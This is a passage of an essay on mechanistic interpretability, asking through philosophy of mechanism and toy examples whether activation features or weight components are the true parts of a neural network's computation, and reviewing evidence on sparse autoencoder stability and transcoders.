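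Activation features suit this test well. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model's answer changed, and each group of features also activated without intervention when the prompt involved that state. Some experiments on networks don't meet the matching condition. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to negative strengths, which never occur in an ordinary run. Setting the features to zero would come closer to meeting the condition.

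Baumgartner and Casini describe an imaginary case in which all three experiments succeed although no influence ever passes from the input through the item to the output. This can happen if the experiments take place under different background conditions, and the input affects the item only under some conditions while the item affects the output only under others. Researchers studying networks can guard against this by changing one word of the prompt and keeping the rest the same.

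The revised test brings the philosophers close to how many researchers already think about networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that recent work in causal interpretability proposes a narrower definition of mechanistic interpretability, under which an explanation must give a complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs through intermediate representations. This makes activations the intermediate steps almost by definition. However, *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revised test reduces the relation between a mechanism and its parts to causal mediation, leaving nothing distinctive about being a part.

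A weight component's matrix does badly on the revised test because we can remove it but can't stimulate it, and no input changes it. The component's use on a run passes all three experiments. For example, one component of W reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 1). On the input (2, 3) it reads 2, and if we hold that amount at 0, the output changes from (5, −1) to (3, −3). On the input (0, 3) it reads 0, and if we force the amount to 2, the output changes from (3, −3) to (5, −1). If we instead change the input from (0, 3) to (2, 3), the amount rises from 0 to 2 and the output changes in the same way.

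This is a fair way to apply the test, because the test is meant for entities together with what they do. Craver and colleagues remark that the worm's neuron exists whether or not somebody touches the worm. It fires only some of the time, and it is a part because it fires. By the same reasoning, the component is a part because it reads 2 and writes (2, 2).

A supporter of the activation view can object that the amount read, 2, is itself an activation, so the experiments would show only that an activation lies between the input and the output. A neuron also changes when it fires, whereas reading 2 changes nothing in the matrix. The reply is that the event includes more than the number 2, because the same amount would lead to a different output if the component wrote along a different direction. The component therefore takes part in what happens between input and output, even though the input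 doesn't affect it.

### The bicycle's bottom bracket

Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that connects the two pedal arms. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. But we can't make the bicycle move by changing the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket. They still count it as a part because it belongs to an event between the pedalling and the moving. They think every mechanism needs such stable structures, which their experiments can't detect. This is one reason they call the test sufficient but not necessary.

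Baumgartner and Casini reply that the bracket is between pedalling and moving in space and time, but not causally, because pedalling does nothing to the bracket. They compare the bracket to the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match and oxygen cause the fire together, but the match doesn't cause the oxygen. A single weight fits this description. If a unit computes y = w × x, the weight w and the input x together determine y, but x has no influence on w.

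If influencing how a causal path works is enough to make something a part, then the bracket counts, but so do gravity, the air temperature and the friction of the road. The natural way to exclude these is to require that a part belong to the bicycle. But Craver and colleagues had dropped the requirement that parts lie within an acting system, because they thought it caused the trouble with the 2007 test.

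This dilemma is less serious for networks than for mechanisms in general. A network has a definite set of weights, and gravity is clearly not among them. Someone who counts weights as parts can therefore require that parts belong to the network, provided they also bring back the idea of a system that acts. But belonging to the network isn't enough to make a weight part of the mechanism behind a particular answer, since most of the network's weights may be irrelevant to that answer.

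### One run or the network's general behaviour

Baumgartner and Casini defend a rival theory. On their view, something is a part if it belongs to a smallest possible set of things, located within the behaviour in space and time, such that nothing can change the behaviour without changing at least one of them. They conclude that the bracket isn't a part of the mechanism for the bicycle's movement, because anything that changes the movement can leave the bracket unchanged. If the behaviour is one run of a network, the same reasoning excludes weights, because a new input changes the run but not the weights.

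The result is different if the behaviour is how the network responds in general. Baumgartner and Casini note that tapping a worm's head, or seeing it retreat, does not change how it responds to taps. Changing that would require, for instance, rewiring its brain. In the small layer, the first output number is the sum of the inputs, whatever the inputs are. Without changing the layer's design, we can alter this behaviour only by changing the first row of W, and any change to that row alters it. The row therefore passes both halves of the 2007 test and is also a part on the rival theory. The activations can vary from run to run without affecting this behaviour.

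So whether weights pass these tests depends on what we want to explain. But Kaiser thinks capacities are not the kind of phenomenon that a mechanism's parts make up, and "the first output is always the sum" looks like a capacity. If she is right, we may explain each occasion on which the layer adds two numbers, but not its general ability to add, and the strongest case for weights would be about the wrong kind of phenomenon.

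There is also a good reason to think that the mechanism of a single run includes the weights in some way. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" to a prompt that mentioned Dallas, it would have answered "Sacramento" if the prompt had mentioned Oakland. In *Mechanisms*, Glennan (2010) argues that claims about what would happen if we changed something are usually true because of the mechanism that connects the cause with the effect. The claim about Oakland is true because of the weights in place on the Dallas run, together with the network's design, and not because of the activations that occurred on that run. This argument doesn't show that the weights are entities.

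Weights change during training, but this doesn't settle whether they are parts of the mechanism that answers a prompt, because learning is a different phenomenon with its own mechanism. In that mechanism, the weights respond to the training data and affect what the network does next. Training explains how the weights came about, as the worm's evolution explains its wiring, and philosophers call this kind of explanation etiological. Being fixed is therefore relative to a period of time, and an entity can change slowly and still be the same entity. For weight components, this requires some way to recognise a component after an update, which Bushnaq and colleagues' proposal for tracking training might provide.

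### Organisation, properties, set-up and background

Weights might belong to a mechanism without being entities in it, most naturally as its organisation. In a diagram of the curve circuit, the neurons are boxes and the weights are the lines between them, so the weights seem to show how the parts are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists location, orientation, order and duration among the kinds of organisation, and connection strength would be a reasonable addition. A mechanism must have organisation, so on this view an explanation that omitted the weights would be incomplete.

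Weight components, however, look more like the things being organised than like the organisation itself. The components of a single matrix add up to the same total in any order, like the grains in the sandpile. The organisation comes from the order of the layers and the nonlinear operations between them.

Another suggestion is that weights are properties of the units. A unit can respond to curves, for example, because of its incoming weights. This works well if each unit has one function, but less well for a component that involves many units, such as the query component that affected several attention heads at once. We could call such a component a property of a whole layer, but then the layers are the entities, and dividing up the weights means dividing up a layer's properties. The suggestion doesn't favour activations either, because an activation is also a property of a unit and differs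 only in lasting for a shorter time.

In the definition from 2000, a mechanism proceeds from set-up conditions to its end. Weights are in place before a run starts, but the calcium in the reticulum is also there before the nerve impulse arrives, and it is still a part of the mechanism. The last layer's weights are used at the end of the run, so calling them set-up conditions leaves out most of what they contribute. In the worm experiments, Craver and colleagues use "startup conditions" for the tap on the head, which is equivalent to the prompt in a network.

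Finally, weights might be background conditions. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Craver's 2007 account treated the beating heart as a background condition for completing a word from its first letters. A person couldn't do it without a heartbeat, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism. Similarly, a network can't produce an answer without electricity, but changing the voltage slightly doesn't turn one answer into another. Changing a weight component can, as the edit to the emoticons showed. Of the four suggestions, this one fits the evidence worst, because background conditions don't normally explain why one outcome occurred rather than another.

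### Idle components

In Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, only a small fraction of the components mattered on an average token. By Kaiser's rule that an entity must take part at least once while the mechanism runs, components that don't matter for a given prediction are not parts of the mechanism for that prediction. They may be parts of a mechanism that we describe over many runs, such as the one the model uses to close brackets.

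It isn't clear whether a theory of parts should be about particular cases or types of mechanism. Craver and colleagues say that their account concerns particular cases and has yet to be extended to types. Baumgartner and Casini answer that the experiments must concern types of event, because a single event happens only once. The gap is smaller for neural networks, because researchers can repeat a run exactly and change one thing. They can check whether a component was idle on a particular run by running the same prompt again without it.

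A component can be idle in different ways. It may read zero, as one component of W does on the input (2, 0). It may also read a large number that makes no difference to the output, as the query component for "it is" does when the text says "she is". Although the query component is doing something, it isn't a part of this mechanism either.

A component can also be a part even though removing it makes no difference. Craver and colleagues give the example of a person's two kidneys, which normally work together. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over, so the experiment fails to show that the removed kidney was a part. Networks can compensate in a similar way. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model make up for a disabled attention layer.

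Causal importance could go wrong in such cases. Suppose either of two components is enough for an answer. The method has to mark at least one of them as important, because unimportant components must be freely removable, but the penalty on importance works against marking both. Baumgartner and Casini's theory handles the kidneys better, because each kidney can belong to a smallest set, and the two needn't belong to the same one.

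Activation features raise the same question. A feature with a strength of zero seems to do nothing, yet the suppressed "can't answer" features mattered to the answer about Michael Jordan. Under Kaiser's idea of passive involvement, those features can be parts of the mechanism because they undergo the suppression. A feature for Hebrew text is idle if nothing in the prompt promotes or suppresses it.

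### Numbers and material things

Kaiser says that entities are material objects located in space and time, but a weight is a number, and so is the strength of a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as mathematical objects that researchers still study by experiment, as naturalists do. If networks are purely mathematical, they may have no mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes relations of mathematical necessity from mechanisms, and it is a mathematical truth that W turns (2, 3) into (5, −1), whether or not any machine does the calculation.

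A weight component can be described at the same level as an activation feature. For example, we can say that a component responds to the start of an emoticon and favours a certain mouth, which describes a step in the model's procedure without mentioning hardware. This counts against using Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account to defend features, rather than weights, as the parts. They compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists can't see directly but have good reason to believe in, and say that features are generally not a network's parameters. They assign the multiplication by weights to the level of implementation, along with the hardware that carries it out, which would place the weights in a lower-level mechanism than the one features explain.

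A better reply defends both activations and weights against the objection. The mechanism is a run on an actual machine, and the numbers describe physical states of that machine in the medium-independent way Rabiza has in mind. The encyclopedia gives this reply some support, since it says that the notion of a "physical" part still needs analysis.

If we insist that parts be material objects, weights may even fit better than activations. A computer keeps a model's weights in memory for as long as the model is loaded, while it usually overwrites the activations soon after using them. But this argument applies to the weights as the computer stores them, not to weight components. For the small layer, the memory holds the four entries of W, not the two components that add up to it. Likewise, on the input (2, 3), it holds the output (5, −1), not the strengths 2 and 3.

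## How to tell a real part from an artefact of the method

Activation features and weight components aren't stored separately in a network, so researchers need a method to obtain them. An autoencoder will return features for almost any collection of activations, and any matrix can be split into pieces. The results are parts of a mechanism only if the divisions between them correspond to something in the network, and a method can produce neat pieces even when they don't.

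### Features of the activations

In January 2025, some of the researchers who developed parameter decomposition argued that activation methods are especially prone to producing artefacts. A method applied to one layer's activations in isolation finds features that describe those activations well, but the rest of the network may not use them.

Activations can reflect patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and all the pairs in its data lie on a complicated curve, but the network processes x and y independently and never uses the curve. Its activations will still lie on a transformed copy of the curve, and an autoencoder may find features for different stretches of that copy. Real data contain far more relationships than a network of limited size can learn to use.

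Even if the network uses the curve, it may divide it differently than an autoencoder does. The autoencoder might learn 500 features, one for each short stretch, while the network relies on 100 directions that are coarse along most of the curve and fine in a few places that matter for its task. Both sets describe the curve, but most features in one have no close match in the other.

To put numbers on the critics' example of coloured shapes, suppose a layer has two units for the colours red and blue and two for the shapes square and circle. A red square gives (1, 0, 1, 0), a red circle (1, 0, 0, 1), a blue square (0, 1, 1, 0) and a blue circle (0, 1, 0, 1). A factored set of features has one direction for each colour and each shape, so two features are active on every input. A composed set has one direction for each coloured shape, so only one is active. Both sets have four directions and reconstruct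 every activation exactly. But the sparsity penalty is 2λ for the factored set and about 1.41λ for the composed set, so training favours the composed set.

Two networks, A and B, could share this layer. In network A, the next layer has a unit with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives 1 for anything red and 0 for anything blue. In network B, the unit has the weights (1, 0, 1, 0), subtracts 1 from the total and turns negative results into zero, so it gives 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three. The factored set suits network A, and the composed set suits network B. Since the layer's activations are the same in both, a method that uses only those activations can't be right about both networks.

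Sparsity doesn't always favour composed features. If three properties of one kind and three of another were present at once, a composed set would need nine active features and a factored set only six. In either case, the network may use the less sparse set.

A network may also use two sets of directions for the same activations. Suppose it represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. One circuit stores facts about elephants and reads along the elephant direction. Another works out whether an animal might trigger an allergy and reads along the furriness direction. An autoencoder that learns the animals will show the allergy circuit as a thousand small connections, and one that learns the attributes will show each fact about elephants as fifty connections. An autoencoder can't include both sets at full strength, because each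 already accounts for the whole activation. A circuit that responds to elephants would be very hard to recognise in a diagram that contained only attributes, even if the attributes are the basic units and an elephant is only a bundle of them.

The critics' last reason is that calculations leave by-products. Suppose three units compute x, x − 1 and x − 2, replacing negative results with zero, and the next layer adds the first to twice each of the others. If x is 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the result is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The result is x² for every whole number from 0 to 3. The next layer uses only the activations' component along (1, 2, 2), but they also vary at right angles to it. This extra variation is a by-product, and an autoencoder can't distinguish it from the variation the next layer uses. The critics expect by-products to be much harder to spot in a layer that computes tens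 of thousands of functions in superposition.

### Replies to the charge

Several researchers found the examples plausible but thought they didn't establish the conclusion. Some proposed causal tests, reasoning that if the network never uses a curve, steering the activations along it should leave the output unchanged, so interventions can separate features of the data from features of the network. The critics replied that nobody has an independent standard for what the output should be after such an edit. Steering along a direction close to one the network uses would also have an effect, so steering gives some evidence that a feature matters but doesn't show that it is one of the network's own units.

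The coloured shapes support both sides. Changing red to blue in the factored set turns a red square's activation into (0, 1, 1, 0). Replacing "red square" with "blue square" in the composed set gives the same activation, and therefore the same output, so this swap alone can't show which set is right. But if we also swap the colour of a circle, we find that changing red to blue lowers the unit's output from 1 to 0 for both shapes in network A, while in network B it does so for the square and leaves the output for the circle unchanged. A series of swaps can therefore show whether colour works as a separate part, because it reveals what the next layer does with the activations.

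Others replied that a network can be described usefully at several levels of abstraction. If we know that a network represents red squares and red circles, we can add up their effects to get the effect of red. The critics answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, because the neurons' values describe a layer perfectly and every feature is some combination of them. Yet hardly anyone accepts a list of neurons as an explanation. The purpose of a decomposition is to work out the right combinations from what the network does next. A defender answered that a list of recognisable concepts is still much more useful than a list of neurons, even if the network combines the concepts differently. That seems right for monitoring a model, but the critics have the better argument about what the parts are, because that question is about how the network combines things.

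Another reply was that researchers already look beyond a single layer, for instance with transcoders. The critics agreed that this was a step in the right direction but thought the usual versions would have similar problems. If a layer only rotates the unused curve, a transcoder can learn to turn features for stretches of the old curve into features for stretches of the rotated one. The attribution graphs described earlier could therefore have the same problems. The critics didn't claim to have proved that activation methods must fail, and experiments are needed to find out how often these problems arise in real networks.

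### Networks that have learned nothing

We can test whether features come from what a network has learned by applying the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In the second, they kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into activations and back, and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave it fresh random noise for every token, so that it received no consistent information about the text.

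They trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest models.

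Features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any one word or topic is usually absent, and that random layers preserve or even increase this sparsity. Their toy experiments gave some support to both ideas.

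So a feature can have a clear description without being part of anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show the features of trained networks are artefacts. They tested only one family of models and one collection of text.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 features and others whose feature directions they fixed at random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The soft-frozen features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones.

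They also ran a causal test, copying some feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checking whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 when they used at least 160 features per token. The soft-frozen version matched or beat them, and completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

This weakens the proposal that steering can confirm that features are real, but less than the soft-frozen scores suggest. A similarity of 0.8 lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, so these directions were only partly random, and the completely random ones did clearly worse. The test also trains a mask to select which features to copy, so a success may show only that some group of features contains the information about the country, not that any one of them is a part.

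Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, three of four kinds of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions. One came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, mostly the most common ones. The true directions are known in this test, unlike in the tests on language models, and the results show that an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions behind the activations.

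### The same data, different seeds

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a number called a seed. If autoencoders find parts that are already there, changing the seed should make little difference to the parts they find. Paulo and Belrose (2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

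The order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the directions the features read and once with the directions they write. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. In two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. EleutherAI, the group both researchers belong to, found about 53% in a similar experiment, so the exact share depends on the set-up.

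With nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features still occurred in only one autoencoder. Some of these had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

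Larger autoencoders agree less across random seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders for Google's Gemini and reports that 91.8% of features had a match under another seed in autoencoders with 512 features, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on less data can match a reference autoencoder on several performance measures without reproducing the same features.

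Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of them. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing stable features worsened the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for unstable features being active less often.

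Different runs found different unstable features, but their directions lay in much the same region of activation space, so they were not pure noise. That region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features occupied. Suppose part of the network's information lies in a plane. Two autoencoders may describe that plane with different directions, one with (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other with (1, 1) and (1, −1). Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data made from 80 unrelated directions and 20 that shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, and the 20 in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers don't claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

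When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. The seed test therefore detected a difference that, in both their experiments and those of Heap and colleagues, a description score could miss.

Stability is limited evidence too, because a method that ignored the network and always returned the same list would be perfectly stable. Every seed might find the stretches of an unused curve, and in the coloured shapes example every seed would tend towards the composed features, because the penalty favours them whatever the starting point. Stability can also come from the experimental setup. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes its own method for making features agree better across seeds, attributes the gains of an earlier method to giving the autoencoders the same starting values. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that directions often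 stay near their initial values during training, which may explain part of the disagreement between seeds.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of features a researcher allows also affects what the features are. Larger autoencoders and transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists splitting as a known problem, along with absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. In an example that Paulo and Belrose mention, an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the general feature may not activate on "lion".

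Absorption comes from the same arithmetic as the composed shapes. Suppose every word that starts with L adds (1, 0) to the activation, and "lion" also adds (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). Representing "lion" with two separate features adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty, while a single "lion" feature along (1, 1) adds only 1.41λ. With the single feature, switching off the general L feature would change nothing on "lion", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the word's first letter.

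When a broad feature splits, a larger autoencoder may no longer contain it. This weakens the defence that splitting only reveals a lower level of organisation, as when a biologist looks closely enough at a muscle filament to see its molecules, because the filament is still there. In the Gemini comparison, however, about 59% of the features in the smallest autoencoder, 73% in the middle one and 48% in the largest of the three had a match in every larger autoencoder tested. These are better candidates for parts than features that appear at only one size.

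### The weights don't choose their own parts

Weight components do well on this last point, because the number that Bushnaq and colleagues found hardly changed when they allowed more. But they also say that a network's parameters form a single vector that doesn't divide into parts in any obvious way, and the matrix W shows why. In the column split we already saw, the components read along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and write along the columns of W. In the row split, they read along the rows of W, and each writes one of the two outputs. There are infinitely many other splits. For example, a mixed split has one component that reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 1), and another that reads along (0, 1) and writes along (2, 0).

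How many components an input needs depends on the split. In the table, s is any number other than zero.

| Input | Column split | Row split | Mixed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, s) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (s, s) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (s, −s) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

As before, the column split is the simplest for the first two kinds of input and the row split for the last two. The mixed split is the simplest for a network that receives only (s, 0) and (s, s). The four weights are the same in every case. Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, doesn't single out one split either. It splits a matrix into pieces whose reading directions are at right angles to one another, as are their writing directions, and both the column split and the row split of W meet that condition.

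The network's next step can also change the count. Suppose it turns negative outputs into zero, as in the earlier two-layer example. For the input (2, 3), W gives (5, −1), which becomes (5, 0). In the row split, the component responsible for the second output writes only the −1, so removing it has no effect. In the column split, we need both components. The critics said an autoencoder lacks this kind of information, and someone who split W without looking at the rest of the network would lack it too. Parameter decomposition gets it by checking how removing components affects the network's output.

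Weight methods also depend on the data that researchers choose. The method in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) trains on both target data and other data, and doubles the penalty on causal importance for the other data, so that the components describe what the network does on the target data.

Critics of weight methods could therefore say that weight components, too, are partly features of the data. This objection is less serious for weight components than for autoencoder features. Weight components have to add up to the weights, and the idle ones have to be removable, so the data mainly help to choose between ways of dividing what the matrix does. An autoencoder can also add features for patterns that the network never uses, such as the curve. If a mechanism's parts depend on the phenomenon, it is not surprising that two networks with the same W but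 different inputs have different parts. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that a division found on one range of inputs holds for all of them.

### Changing activations and removing weights

Interventions are the most direct way to check whether the pieces matter, but their results depend on the researcher's choice of baseline. The baseline is the value that replaces an activation when someone patches it during a run. In the two-layer example with the input (2, 3), setting the strength of the feature along (1, −1) to 0 reduced the second output from 5 to 0. Setting the strength to 1, perhaps because that is its average, reduces the output to 2. Copying the value 5 from a run on the input (2, 5) raises the output to 7. Patching the same feature can therefore lower or raise the output, by different amounts, depending on the baseline.

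A patch can also put the network in a state that no input produces. If we switch off "red" for a red square, the activation becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), a square without a colour. Later layers never received such an activation during training, so we may learn little from their response about how they process ordinary squares. Replacing red with blue avoids this problem.

The direction that detects a property may be the wrong one to add to the activation when changing that property. Suppose the next layer measures one property along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both measurements by 1, while adding (1, −1) raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. A researcher who added (1, 0) could therefore attribute to the first property an effect caused by the second.

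Removing a weight component implicitly chooses a baseline of zero, because on a single run it is the same as setting the amount the component writes to zero. This can produce an impossible state. For example, removing the row-split component that writes the first output gives (0, −1) on the input (2, 3), and W never produces that output from inputs that are zero or positive. The weight intervention is different because we remove the same component on every run and can compare the results.

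The harder choice is which combinations of components to remove. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, more than 9,700 live components were idle on an average token. The number of possible combinations of these has more than 2,900 digits, so nobody can try them all. Even the lookup table could pass a test that removes all the idle components at once. The random removals that Bushnaq and colleagues first used show only whether removing typical combinations is harmless, and the result of an adversarial search depends on how long it runs.

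Patching an activation can show that a direction matters to a behaviour on a particular run, given a baseline. Removing a weight component can show whether the network depends on it for a behaviour, and on which runs, given a rule for what happens to the other components. Neither result alone shows that the direction or component is one part rather than half of one or a mixture of several. Mutual manipulability has the same limitation, because it applies to an item that somebody has already picked out.

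To support a division, researchers need to show that a piece behaves as a unit across many cases. The swaps of red and blue in network A showed this for colour, because they had the same effect for squares and circles. The evidence for a feature in a real network would be stronger if the feature also reappeared with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and if nothing like it appeared in a random network.

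Even then, it may remain undecided which division is right. If the four kinds of input in the table are equally common, all three splits of W need 1.5 components on average. Including both the column and row splits, each at half strength, is worse, because every input then needs three components. Unless something later in the network favours one split, there is no reason to call its components the parts. It is more accurate to count the whole of W as one part, just as the plane that different autoencoders all find is a better candidate for a part than any of the directions they find within it.

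## Do the two decompositions describe one mechanism or two?

Suppose researchers divide one network into activation features and also into weight components, and both sets pass the tests for real parts. For the new mechanists, a mechanism consists of whatever is responsible for a particular phenomenon. So the two sets describe one mechanism if they explain the same phenomenon and we can match their parts with none left over.

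The match need not be one to one. One biologist may explain contraction by filaments and another by the molecules in them, and they can still agree on which molecules make up each filament. There is a remainder if something on one list affects the phenomenon but corresponds to nothing on the other. The row split and the column split of W both add up to W, but no component of one equals a component of the other, so they match only as wholes.

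### A transcoder as a decomposition of the weights

Cao and colleagues offer an unusually direct match between the two kinds of decomposition. A transcoder feature reads an activation x along one direction, set by the encoder, and writes along another, set by the decoder. They call the encoder direction v and the decoder direction u, and treat the pair as a weight component whose gate, g, opens whenever v · x is positive. The component then contributes:

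g (v · x) u = max(0, v · x) u

The right-hand side is what the transcoder feature contributes, if we ignore the offset that transcoders usually add. The strength of the activation feature therefore equals the amount that the weight component reads. On this interpretation, training a transcoder also decomposes the weights.

But a transcoder's pieces need not add up to the weights. Consider a transcoder for W with two features. One reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 1), and the other reads along (−1, 1) and writes along (1, −1). For the input (2, 0), the features read 2 and −2, so only the first is active and the output is (2, 2). For (0, 3), they read −3 and 3, so only the second is active and the output is (3, −3). Both outputs match W's, as does the output for any input with one positive number and one zero. Yet the pieces add up to a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (2, −2), which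 is not W. For the input (2, 3), the transcoder gives (1, −1) instead of (5, −1).

Training can't rule this out if the recorded inputs never mix the two numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists Jacobian matching as one proposed remedy. It penalises a transcoder if small changes in the input affect its output differently from the network's. If the input changes from (2, 0) to (2, 0.1), W's output changes to (2.1, 1.9) and the faulty transcoder's to (1.9, 1.9), so the penalty would detect this fault. It wouldn't help us choose between the row and column splits, which respond identically to every change when all their components are switched on.

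When Cao and colleagues required a transcoder's pieces to add up to the matrix, its matching score on Qwen-3-8B fell from 0.64 to 0.22. This suggests that the ordinary transcoder's pieces weren't close to adding up to the matrix, since otherwise the requirement should have changed little. The score didn't fall on GPT-2 small, so the gap between the sum of the pieces and the matrix may be larger for some matrices than for others.

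The correspondence is also narrower than it looks, because Cao and colleagues fitted each transcoder to a single matrix. The transcoders in attribution graphs replace a whole MLP layer, which has two matrices with a nonlinear operation between them. Because of that operation, an earlier feature's effect on the MLP's output depends on which neurons the rest of the input activates. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used transcoders to get around this problem. Transcoder features are connected by fixed weights, and each edge of an attribution graph is based on one of these weights.

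In the earlier two-layer example, both layers have the weights W and the operation between them turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder with two features reproduces this computation for inputs without negative numbers. One feature reads and writes along (1, 1), and the other reads and writes along (1, −1). For (2, 3), they read 5 and −1, so only the feature along (1, 1) is active and the output is (5, 5), as before. Each feature corresponds to a component of the first matrix, the nonlinear operation at one unit, and a component of the second matrix. Multiplying each feature's write direction by its read direction gives a matrix, and the two resulting matrices add up to one that doubles every input, which is neither of the two weight matrices.

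This match is complete only because the transcoder has exactly one feature for each unit. People train transcoders because units often make poor parts, and they usually allow many more features than the layer has units. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a replacement can perform computations that the original layer can't represent. Researchers therefore need some idea of the form of the network's computation before choosing a suitable replacement. A transcoder has the form of a weight decomposition, but it may not decompose the network's actual weights.

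### Three explanations of one behaviour

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and have explained it in terms of attention heads, activation features and weight components.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained the behavior in terms of heads. On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. To find the heads responsible, they replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how this changed the model's preference. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

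Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then stop later heads from attending to "John", and name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a longer route. Negative name mover heads push the output away from the right answer, and backup name mover heads do the copying only if a researcher has disabled the usual name mover heads.

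Ge and colleagues explained the task with activation features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the token embeddings and attention outputs and replaced the MLP layers with transcoders to trace the answer back from feature to feature. They report that the result agrees closely with the circuit of heads. They also found subtle differences between the mechanisms for "When Mary and John went" and "When John and Mary went", which earlier work had treated as the same.

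Another of their examples from the same model shows how features and heads work together. A text mentions "WebM", which the model reads as the tokens "Web" and "M". When "Web" appears again, the model has to predict "M". A feature for "Web" on the later token matches a feature for "the previous token was Web" on the earlier "M", so an induction head in layer 5 attends to that "M" and copies it. One feature for "M" supplies 35% of the strength of the feature that predicts "M", and seven others supply another 33%. The information that "M" came after "Web" arrives mainly through head 2 of layer 2, which is also one of the previous token heads in the circuit for names.

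Cao and colleagues used the prompt about Mary and John to look for weight components inside the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They picked one head from each class they studied.

| What happens | Attention heads | Weight components |
|---|---|---|
| The model records which name came before "went" | A previous token head attends from "went" to "John" | Components for "John" and for names in general feed components for words that follow a name |
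| The model notices that "John" has occurred before | A duplicate token head attends from the second "John" to the first | Query and key components for "John" match, and an output component is active on repeated names |
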